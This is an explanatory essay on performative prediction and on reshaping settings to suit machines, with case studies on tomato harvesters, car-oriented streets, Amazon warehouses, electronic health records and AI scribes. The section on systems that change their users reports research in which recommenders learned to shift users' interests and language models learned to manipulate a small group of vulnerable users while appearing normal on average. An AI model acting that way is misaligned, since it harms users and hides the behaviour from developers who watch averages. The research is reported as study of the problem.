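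In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the parameters θ (the adjustable numbers in a model) that give the smallest average error on data from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people use the model with parameters θ. A model θ* is *stable* if it is the best fit to the data that it itself produces:

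θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), where Z comes from D(θ*)

Here Z is a single case, such as one borrower and whether he repaid, and ℓ is the model's error on that case.

To put numbers on one of the paper's examples, suppose a school uses software to predict each pupil's chance of passing an exam. The pupils fall into two groups of equal size, and without the software 70% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker group would pass. Teachers give more attention to pupils with better forecasts, so the pass rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points a forecast is above 50%, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points below. The school retrains the software each year on the previous year's results.

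| Year | Forecast, stronger group | Pass rate, stronger group | Forecast, weaker group | Pass rate, weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% | 26% | 25.2% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 25.2% | 25.04% |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how fast that function's slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the school, ε is 0.2 and β equals γ, so the distance falls to a fifth each year, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

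If people respond too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never produce a stable model. Suppose a traffic app predicts a jam on a road and every driver avoids the road. After retraining on data from the empty road, the app predicts no jam, so every driver takes the road and causes one. The app keeps switching between the two predictions, and each is wrong.

The proof treats a small change in the parameters as a small change in the model, but people respond to a model's predictions, not its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore models the data as depending on the predictions.

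A stable model can be accurate and still do harm. At the school, the final forecasts match the results exactly, so checking their accuracy wouldn't reveal that forecasting has lowered the weaker group's pass rate from 30% to 25%. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework doesn't consider the case where nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. To find that effect, the school would need to compare its results with those of similar schools that don't use the software.

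The model with the smallest error after deployment would forecast pass rates of 83.3% for the stronger group and 16.7% for the weaker one, and the actual rates would be 76.7% and 23.3%. These forecasts are too extreme, but their average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because the results are now closer to certain and so easier to predict. A developer who chose the model only by its error would therefore widen the gap between the two groups of pupils.

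The same mathematics covers gaming. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank whose applicants could alter some of their details, such as the number of credit lines they had open, to get a better score. In the simulation, these changes had no effect on whether applicants would repay. The data also shift in the school example, but there the pupils' actual performance changes.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

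A learning system can learn to exploit its influence on people even if nobody intends it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender that predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by making better predictions, as its developers want, or by making the users more predictable.

Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of when a system takes the unwanted route of changing what it has to predict. A program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so it should predict zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero on the next turn. The program can thus make its later task easier by accepting a larger error now.

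An ordinary learning algorithm, which only corrects its current errors, passed the test by predicting close to zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. These programs often failed the test, because those that happened to make their own task easier scored better and so were copied more, although the researchers had not changed the goal.

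The researchers found a similar effect in a simulated news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically ended up consisting of a single type of user.

The simulation by Krueger and colleagues shows that a change in the training method can make a system exploit whatever influence it has. It doesn't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers built this influence into the simulation. As a remedy, they tried repeatedly moving the programs between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the changes it had made. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

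Language models can learn to exploit users selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the size of the risk to real people remains uncertain.

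### Whether better systems need less adjustment

People should have to adjust less to machines' limitations as the machines become more capable. Nobody needs to speak slowly to an assistant that understands normal speech, and a taxi that can close its own door doesn't need a DoorDash driver to close it. This fits Floridi's view that more sophisticated machines need less enveloping.

Gaming has a different cause. Companies choose their words carefully because investors' decisions affect the share price, and software that reads better doesn't remove that incentive. A more capable system can reduce gaming only by making it harder to look good without being good. For instance, an employer could have applicants solve a problem instead of describing how analytical they are. Some applicants would then practise solving problems and get better at it.

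Better AI systems could also have more influence on how people write and speak. A writer will probably ignore clumsy suggestions, but she may accept most suggestions that are fluent and save her time.

The effect that Goergen and colleagues found depends on what people believe about AI, so it could persist after the technology has changed. People believed machines were coldly logical long before chatbots could write a sympathetic letter. Researchers could test whether experience with such chatbots corrects this belief by repeating the studies every few years and comparing people who use them daily with people who hardly use them. If it does, the daily users should be the first to stop hiding their intuition from an AI assessor.

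## What changed settings have cost people, and whether they can be undone

A change counts as drift from human needs if people made it to let a machine work, it deprives some people of something they need, those people neither chose it nor can reasonably avoid it, and the loss lasts. Four real changes test this definition better than the invented clinic that closed its desk: tomatoes bred for a harvesting machine, streets cleared for cars, warehouses rebuilt for robots, and medical records moved onto computers.

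The tomato harvester and the car worked without AI, but they bear on Floridi's argument because people changed the tomato plant and the street to make up for what the machines couldn't do. Historians and journalists chose all four cases because people had complained about them, so the cases can show how enveloping does harm but not how often.

### Tomatoes that a machine can pick

A person can pick only the ripe tomatoes, without crushing them, and come back another day for the rest. A harvesting machine goes through the field once and destroys the plants. It pulls them out of the earth and passes them over blades, shakers and conveyor belts, while people riding on the machine sort the good fruit from the bad (De la Peña, 2013). An ordinary tomato crop would have come out either unripe or crushed.

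Scientists at the University of California, Davis, therefore changed the tomato. They expected farmers to lose the Mexican labourers who came under the bracero programme, which ended in 1964. In the 1950s the scientists began developing new varieties and harvesters to suit each other, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016). The new plants bore firm fruit that ripened at about the same time and came off the vine easily. This is a physical envelope in which a living thing was altered.

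Farmers adopted the pair quickly. Choices (2012) reports that early machines carried 12 sorters and needed 2.9 hours of labour per ton, 60% less than picking by hand, and that within five years they harvested 95% of California's processing tomatoes. Small growers were the clearest losers. The machines were expensive, so a farm needed a lot of land to pay for one, and FERN reports that they soon displaced 80% of the state's tomato growers. Langdon Winner writes in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

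The effect on farm workers is harder to establish. More tomatoes meant more work in canneries, and Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* concludes that the overall effect on farm labour is unknown. In an econometric simulation of the industry with and without the harvester, new jobs in assembly and canning made up for much of the lost harvest work, though cannery jobs would have been little help to pickers who lived far away. The economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler calculated in 1970 that the harvester would have been worth its cost even if someone had compensated the displaced workers for their lost wages, but this compensation was hypothetical.

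How much the harvester harmed growers and pickers depends largely on what would have happened without it. FERN mentions one account in which production would have moved to Mexico. In that case, many of them would have lost their income anyway, and the harvester saved the rest of the industry. If the farms would have stayed, the change meets all four conditions for the small growers. They couldn't avoid it by continuing to pick by hand, because the price of tomatoes fell to a level that suited farms with machines.

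The harvester is mostly not the cause of the best-known complaint, which is about taste. The hard tomato became a symbol of what machines had done to food after the campaigner Jim Hightower published *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times* in 1972, an attack on public universities for serving large farms. But machine-harvested tomatoes go into ketchup, paste and tins. People pick most fresh supermarket tomatoes by hand, often while they are green, so that they survive the journey. In 2012, Ann Powell and colleagues traced part of the loss of flavour to a mutation that reduces the sugar in ripe fruit. Breeders had favoured the even, pale colour it gives unripe fruit for decades.

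Even if the harvester were to blame for bland tomatoes, they wouldn't count as drift, because people don't need a tasty tomato the way they need an income, and those who want one can usually find it. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021) credits the harvester with prompting a countermovement of small growers and local food advocates.

### Streets cleared for cars

The historian Peter Norton describes a much larger change in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). In American cities in 1910, people walked in the street wherever they liked, children played there, and pedlars sold from carts. Custom and the courts generally expected drivers of fast vehicles to look out for everyone else. When cars began to kill large numbers of people, many of them children, newspapers and grieving parents blamed the cars.

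One possible response was to change the car. In 1923, more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited it to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against it, and voters rejected it. Norton argues that the fight convinced the industry to change the street instead. The industry promoted the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed where they pleased. A "jay" was an ignorant person from the countryside, so the word suggested that these pedestrians didn't know how to behave in a city. Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, and a model ordinance supported by the federal government spread similar rules to other cities.

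Cars can drive among pedestrians, but only slowly. The rules were meant to let them go fast, which satisfies the first condition. People on foot lost a safe way to get around, and children lost a place to play. These losses have continued for a century, and drivers killed more than 7,000 pedestrians in the United States in 2023.

The condition about choice is harder to apply. Cincinnati's voters could have had slow cars but rejected them, which makes it difficult to say that the change was forced on the city. But the children who played in the street had no vote, and neither did people who moved there later. A majority can also choose a change for a minority who can't avoid it, such as people too poor or too old to drive.

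Norton's evidence comes from newspapers, court decisions and the records of motoring clubs and safety councils. These sources are good evidence of how people argued about streets, but weaker evidence that the industry's campaign decided the outcome, because the millions of people who bought cars in the 1920s might have demanded clear roads without it.

Asking people today wouldn't settle whether the change was worth it. Most Americans grew up with the modern street and would hate to lose it, and they live too far from work to get there comfortably without a car. They may be right, but they may also have adapted their wishes to what is available, which Winner calls reverse adaptation. Asking tomato growers wouldn't settle the question either, because the ones left to interview are those who could afford the machine.

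### What robots do to warehouse injuries

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines bring the shelves to workers who stand at stations, which removes the long walks and much of the heavy lifting. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) distinguishes severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, which keep people off work, from non-severe ones, which often lead to lighter duties but no absence. The non-severe injuries are mostly sprains, strains and the effects of repetitive motion. If a traditional warehouse with 1,000 workers had 30 injuries of each kind in a year, a robotic one of the same size would have 18 severe injuries and 53 non-severe ones, at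 the rates in the study. Twelve fewer people would miss work, and 23 more would work with an injury.

The researchers used yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They also looked at Prime Day and the weeks around Black Friday, when orders surge, and found that sprains and strains rose more in the robotic warehouses than in the traditional ones. The robots were the same in busy and quiet weeks, which suggests that the pace of work was a cause.

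Workers gave similar accounts in online posts that the researchers collected. Those at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting", but some reported having to pick items at two or three times the rate of colleagues elsewhere. Carrier Management (2020), citing an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, gives rates of about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones. Because workers at robotic sites no longer walk between shelves, they have no natural pause between picks.

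A report backed by trade unions seems to contradict the good half of this finding. According to OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*, the report put the 2019 rate of serious injuries at 7.9 per 100 workers in robotic facilities, 54% higher than in the others. The disagreement may be largely about definitions. The Strategic Organizing Center, which produced the report, counts an injury as serious if the worker needs either time off or lighter duties, so its figure combines much of what Burtch and colleagues separate and can rise if strains increase by more than fractures decrease.

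The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) shows a similar shift across all of Amazon's American operations, using figures the company reported to the federal safety regulator. The rates are per 100 full-time workers.

| Year | Time off work | Lighter duties | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
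| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

These figures don't separate robotic sites from others, so they can't show that robots caused the shift. Employers could also have caused it by reassigning injured workers. Finding a seated job for someone with a bad back turns an absence into a case of lighter duties, even though the back is no better. Injuries classed as "non-severe" can still be serious. The 29,070 cases of lighter duties in 2024 lasted an average of 58 days each.

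Amazon reports further progress in 2025. It says that over six years, injuries involving time off work fell by 79% at its American warehouses, and all recordable injuries fell by 39%. It also says that strains and similar disorders make up more than half of its recordable injuries.

Managers set the faster pace that robots make possible. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, describes an internal Amazon project that worked out how many picks a person could do without risking a back injury. Amazon declined to impose the limit. Another project examined two temporary pandemic policies, more time off and no discipline for slow work. It found that both reduced the risk of injury and recommended keeping them, but company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report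 alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*.

Amazon rejects the committee's conclusions and disputes that faster work has led to more injuries. Its falling injury rates don't show whether faster work causes injuries, because better equipment and training could lower the rates even if faster work raises them.

The warehouse meets the first two conditions of the test, though the harm comes from the layout and the work rate together. Whether workers can avoid it depends on what other jobs the area offers. The loss may be temporary or permanent, since a strained wrist can heal in two weeks or hurt for life. This is the easiest of the four cases to fix, because Amazon could slow the stations without moving any robots.

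### Doctors and the electronic record

In 2008, fewer than one in ten American hospitals had even basic electronic health records. The government offered hospitals and doctors tens of billions of dollars to adopt them, and by 2015 more than eight in ten hospitals had them. Patients gained a good deal. Pharmacists no longer have to guess at doctors' handwriting, hospital staff can see test results from the day they arrive, and software can warn of dangerous drug combinations.

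Much of this took up doctors' time. For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Christine Sinsky and colleagues had observers follow 57 doctors for 430 hours. For every hour the doctors spent face to face with patients, they spent nearly two on the electronic record and other desk work. Many did another hour or two at home in the evening. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* cites a finding that 75% of healthcare providers think the electronic record contributes to burnout.

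Some of this work exists because software can't read a doctor's prose reliably enough to count things in it. If a hospital has to report how many diabetic patients had a foot examination, the doctor has to tick a box for each examination, and these boxes are an informational envelope that the doctor maintains.

But the computer isn't the only reason doctors' notes grew. Lance Downing, David Bates and Christopher Longhurst pointed out in 2018 that American doctors' notes were nearly four times as long as notes written in other countries with the same software. They blamed American rules on billing and compliance. An insurer that wants written proof of a long consultation before paying for it would want that proof whether the doctor kept records on paper or on a computer.

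The first condition is therefore only partly true, since the tick boxes meet it but the padding for insurers doesn't. The other conditions hold fairly well for the tick boxes. Patients lose a doctor's attention, neither they nor most doctors had a say in the design, and a doctor employed by a hospital can't keep a paper chart instead.

### Refusing, tolerating and redesigning

Floridi's three responses to harmful changes are rejection, critical acceptance and proactive design. San Francisco chose rejection in 1959, when its Board of Supervisors cancelled seven of the ten freeways planned for the city after residents protested that the roads would ruin their neighbourhoods. The city still had cars and streets, and had rejected only one way of fitting them together.

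Critical acceptance means knowingly putting up with a distortion. Many American clinics responded to the electronic record by hiring scribes, often students who hoped to go to medical school, to sit in the consulting room and type so that the doctor could look at the patient again. The record took as much work to fill in as before, and the clinic now paid a second person to do it.

Proactive design means building technology that requires less of its users. The obvious next step for the clinics was software that could do the scribe's job. Such software is a good test of the view that people will have to adapt less as AI improves, because it is supposed to relieve doctors of work that earlier technology created for them.

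### Software that takes the notes

An AI scribe records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, then drafts a note, which the doctor checks and signs. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, an early study, followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems. Among those in outpatient clinics, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no comparison group, so clinicians may have felt better because someone was paying attention to their paperwork, rather than because of the scribe itself.

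Randomised trials deal with that problem better, and they show smaller effects. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. For two months, a third of them had access to a scribe called Nabla, a third had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and the rest worked as usual. Compared with the control group, doctors with Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5%. Doctors with DAX cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. The two products' uncertainty ranges overlap a great deal, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is better.

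The doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which must have diluted any benefit. But low use can't explain the difference between the products, because doctors used DAX slightly more than Nabla. Scores for burnout and workload improved somewhat with both products. The doctors also reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained inaccuracies important enough to affect care. Checking for these takes time, so doctors would save more time if they stopped checking.

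A trial at the University of Wisconsin gave the software to all participating clinicians in random order, so that those still waiting served as the comparison. It involved 66 clinicians in three waves of 22, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Those with the software spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation. Consultant360 quotes the researchers' conclusion that the software reduced exhaustion but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) states that the software company didn't fund the work, but the clinicians knew whether they had the software when they answered questions about how tired they felt.

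Reviews published in 2026 differ on how strong this evidence is. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (2026) adds a third randomised trial, in which clinicians tried two scribes in turn, had less burnout and spent less time writing notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion. Its combined results showed that scribes reduced documentation time on average, but the uncertainty ranged from a large saving to a moderate increase.

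How the saved time is used matters as much as how much is saved. A study of about 8,600 clinicians at five American institutions compared 1,809 who adopted an AI scribe with colleagues who didn't. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* adds that the time they spent on records outside working hours didn't change significantly. The extra appointments help people waiting to be seen, but they are also a milder version of what happened in the warehouse, where a machine took over the walking and managers filled the time with more picking.

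Documentation time fell three times as much for clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits, but they chose how often to use it and may have been the ones it suited best.

So the more capable machine does restore some of what doctors lost to the older one, but it doesn't remove the reason for the work. The insurer still wants a long note, and the hospital still wants its boxes filled in. The scribe could even make these requirements harder to change, because a doctor who no longer suffers from the length of the notes has less reason to campaign for shorter ones. Insurers may also ask for more if they notice that notes now take less effort to produce.

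### Keeping a way in without a screen

Some people are about to lose the old way of doing things before machines have improved enough to suit them. Several governments have passed laws to keep the old way available. Massachusetts has required shops to take cash since 1978. Philadelphia, San Francisco and New York City passed similar laws in 2019 and 2020, as more shops began to accept only cards and phones. The councillors who backed these laws argued that cashless shops shut out people without bank accounts, who are more likely to be poor.

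The laws and the publicity around them pushed some companies to accept cash. Amazon had designed its Go shops so that customers could pay through an app and walk out with their goods, but it began accepting cash in them in 2019. The salad chain Sweetgreen, which had stopped taking cash in 2017, also started again in 2019. These decisions don't show how many people had gone without because they could only pay in cash, or how many came back.

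A right to pay in cash is also little use to someone who can't get any. Sweden, where few people still use cash in shops, has required its largest banks since 2021 to provide places to withdraw it. In 2024, Britain's financial regulator introduced rules requiring banks to assess what a community will lose when a branch or cash machine closes, and to fill significant gaps. British banks had opened more than 100 shared branches by early 2025, but they had closed thousands of their own in the previous decade, so the rules soften the loss for some towns without reversing it.

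Campaigns can win changes without a new law. In 2022, Carlos San Juan, a 78-year-old retired Spanish doctor who had trouble using cash machines, collected more than 600,000 signatures under the slogan "I'm old, not an idiot". Within weeks, Spain's banks agreed to longer counter hours and priority for older customers.

In 2023, train companies in England proposed closing almost all of their ticket offices. According to the industry, passengers bought only about 12% of tickets there. About 750,000 people and organisations responded to the consultation, disabled passengers' groups objected strongly, and the government asked the companies to drop the plan. Most respondents can't have depended on a ticket office. This is encouraging for the clinic's 200 patients, who would need support from many people who rarely use the desk.

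The ticket offices stayed open, but as at the clinic's desk, each sale will cost more when other customers stop using them, so the companies will have a stronger case for closing them next time. A legal guarantee can resist this pressure for longer than a successful protest can. In January 2024 the Brussels region passed one that requires public offices to offer a counter, a telephone line or post alongside their online services. Groups that work with adults who struggle to read criticised it because it exempts an office if the alternative would be a disproportionate burden.

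There is little evidence on whether these measures help, because offices count the people who use a website far more often than the people who gave up. To test whether a guarantee helps, researchers could compare the share of eligible people who claim a benefit in towns that kept a counter with the share in similar towns that didn't.

### Why some changes are harder to undo

Jaywalking laws have turned out to be easy to repeal, but the six-lane roads that people may now legally cross remain. Virginia barred the police from stopping people for jaywalking in 2021, California largely decriminalised it in 2023, and New York City legalised it in 2024.

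Restoring a changed place can cost more than it is worth. Keeping the clinic's desk open would have brought a net benefit of £40,000 a year, but if rebuilding the reception area costs £400,000, the reopened desk would take ten years to recover that. So the desk may not be worth reopening, even though it was worth keeping and nobody's needs have changed. People also tend to treat money they have already spent as a reason to carry on, although they can't get it back whatever they decide.

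San Francisco did build one stretch of raised freeway along its waterfront, the Embarcadero. Many residents hated it, yet in 1986 voters rejected a proposal to pull it down. Three years later an earthquake damaged it so badly that the city would have had to pay a great deal either to repair it or to remove it. The freeway's effect on the waterfront hadn't changed since the vote, but keeping it had become more expensive. The city replaced it with a boulevard with trams and palm trees.

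Shared standards are another kind of obstacle because no single person or organisation can undo them. A doctor who went back to paper would still have to deal with a laboratory that takes electronic orders for blood tests and an insurer that takes electronic claims. A tomato grower who returned to hand picking would have to sell to a cannery at prices set by farms with machines. In both cases, the first to leave would bear all the expense and extra work and get little of the benefit.

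Skills disappear too. In May 2024, a cyberattack cut off Ascension, a chain of about 140 American hospitals, from its electronic records for about a month. Staff went back to paper, and nurses and doctors described delayed test results and mistakes with medication. Paper had once worked well enough in the same hospitals, but it had depended on printed forms, clerks who carried them, and habits that younger staff had never learned. Such a loss can begin years before a machine takes over, through what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment".

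The hardest changes to undo are those that have removed the alternative, because nobody can compare the two any more. While a town has one bank branch left, its customers can see what people without one have lost. After it closes, the people who would have used it move, get help from a relative or go without, and nobody can see that there is still demand for a branch. This is a good reason to protect the last branch even when it looks wasteful.

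Some parts of a change are easier to undo than others. Seed banks still hold the tomatoes that growers planted before the harvester, so a gardener can still grow them, but the thousands of small farms that disappeared aren't coming back. An informational envelope is often easier to remove than a physical one, as long as other people's systems don't depend on it. A robotaxi company, for example, can delete its map of a street overnight.

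The Netherlands has reversed more of the changes made to its streets for cars than most countries have. In 1971, traffic killed about 3,300 people there, more than 400 of them children. Parents and cyclists blocked roads in a protest campaign called Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder"). Over the following decades, Dutch towns narrowed residential streets, slowed the cars and built separate paths for bicycles. Traffic deaths have fallen below 700 a year, although seat belts, safer cars and better hospitals account for some of the decline.

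Dutch towns did much of this work when a street was already due for new paving or sewers, so a narrower road with trees cost little more than rebuilding the old layout. Buildings, machines and software contracts also need replacing eventually, and each replacement is a chance to ask whether the people who use the place still want it arranged for the machine.
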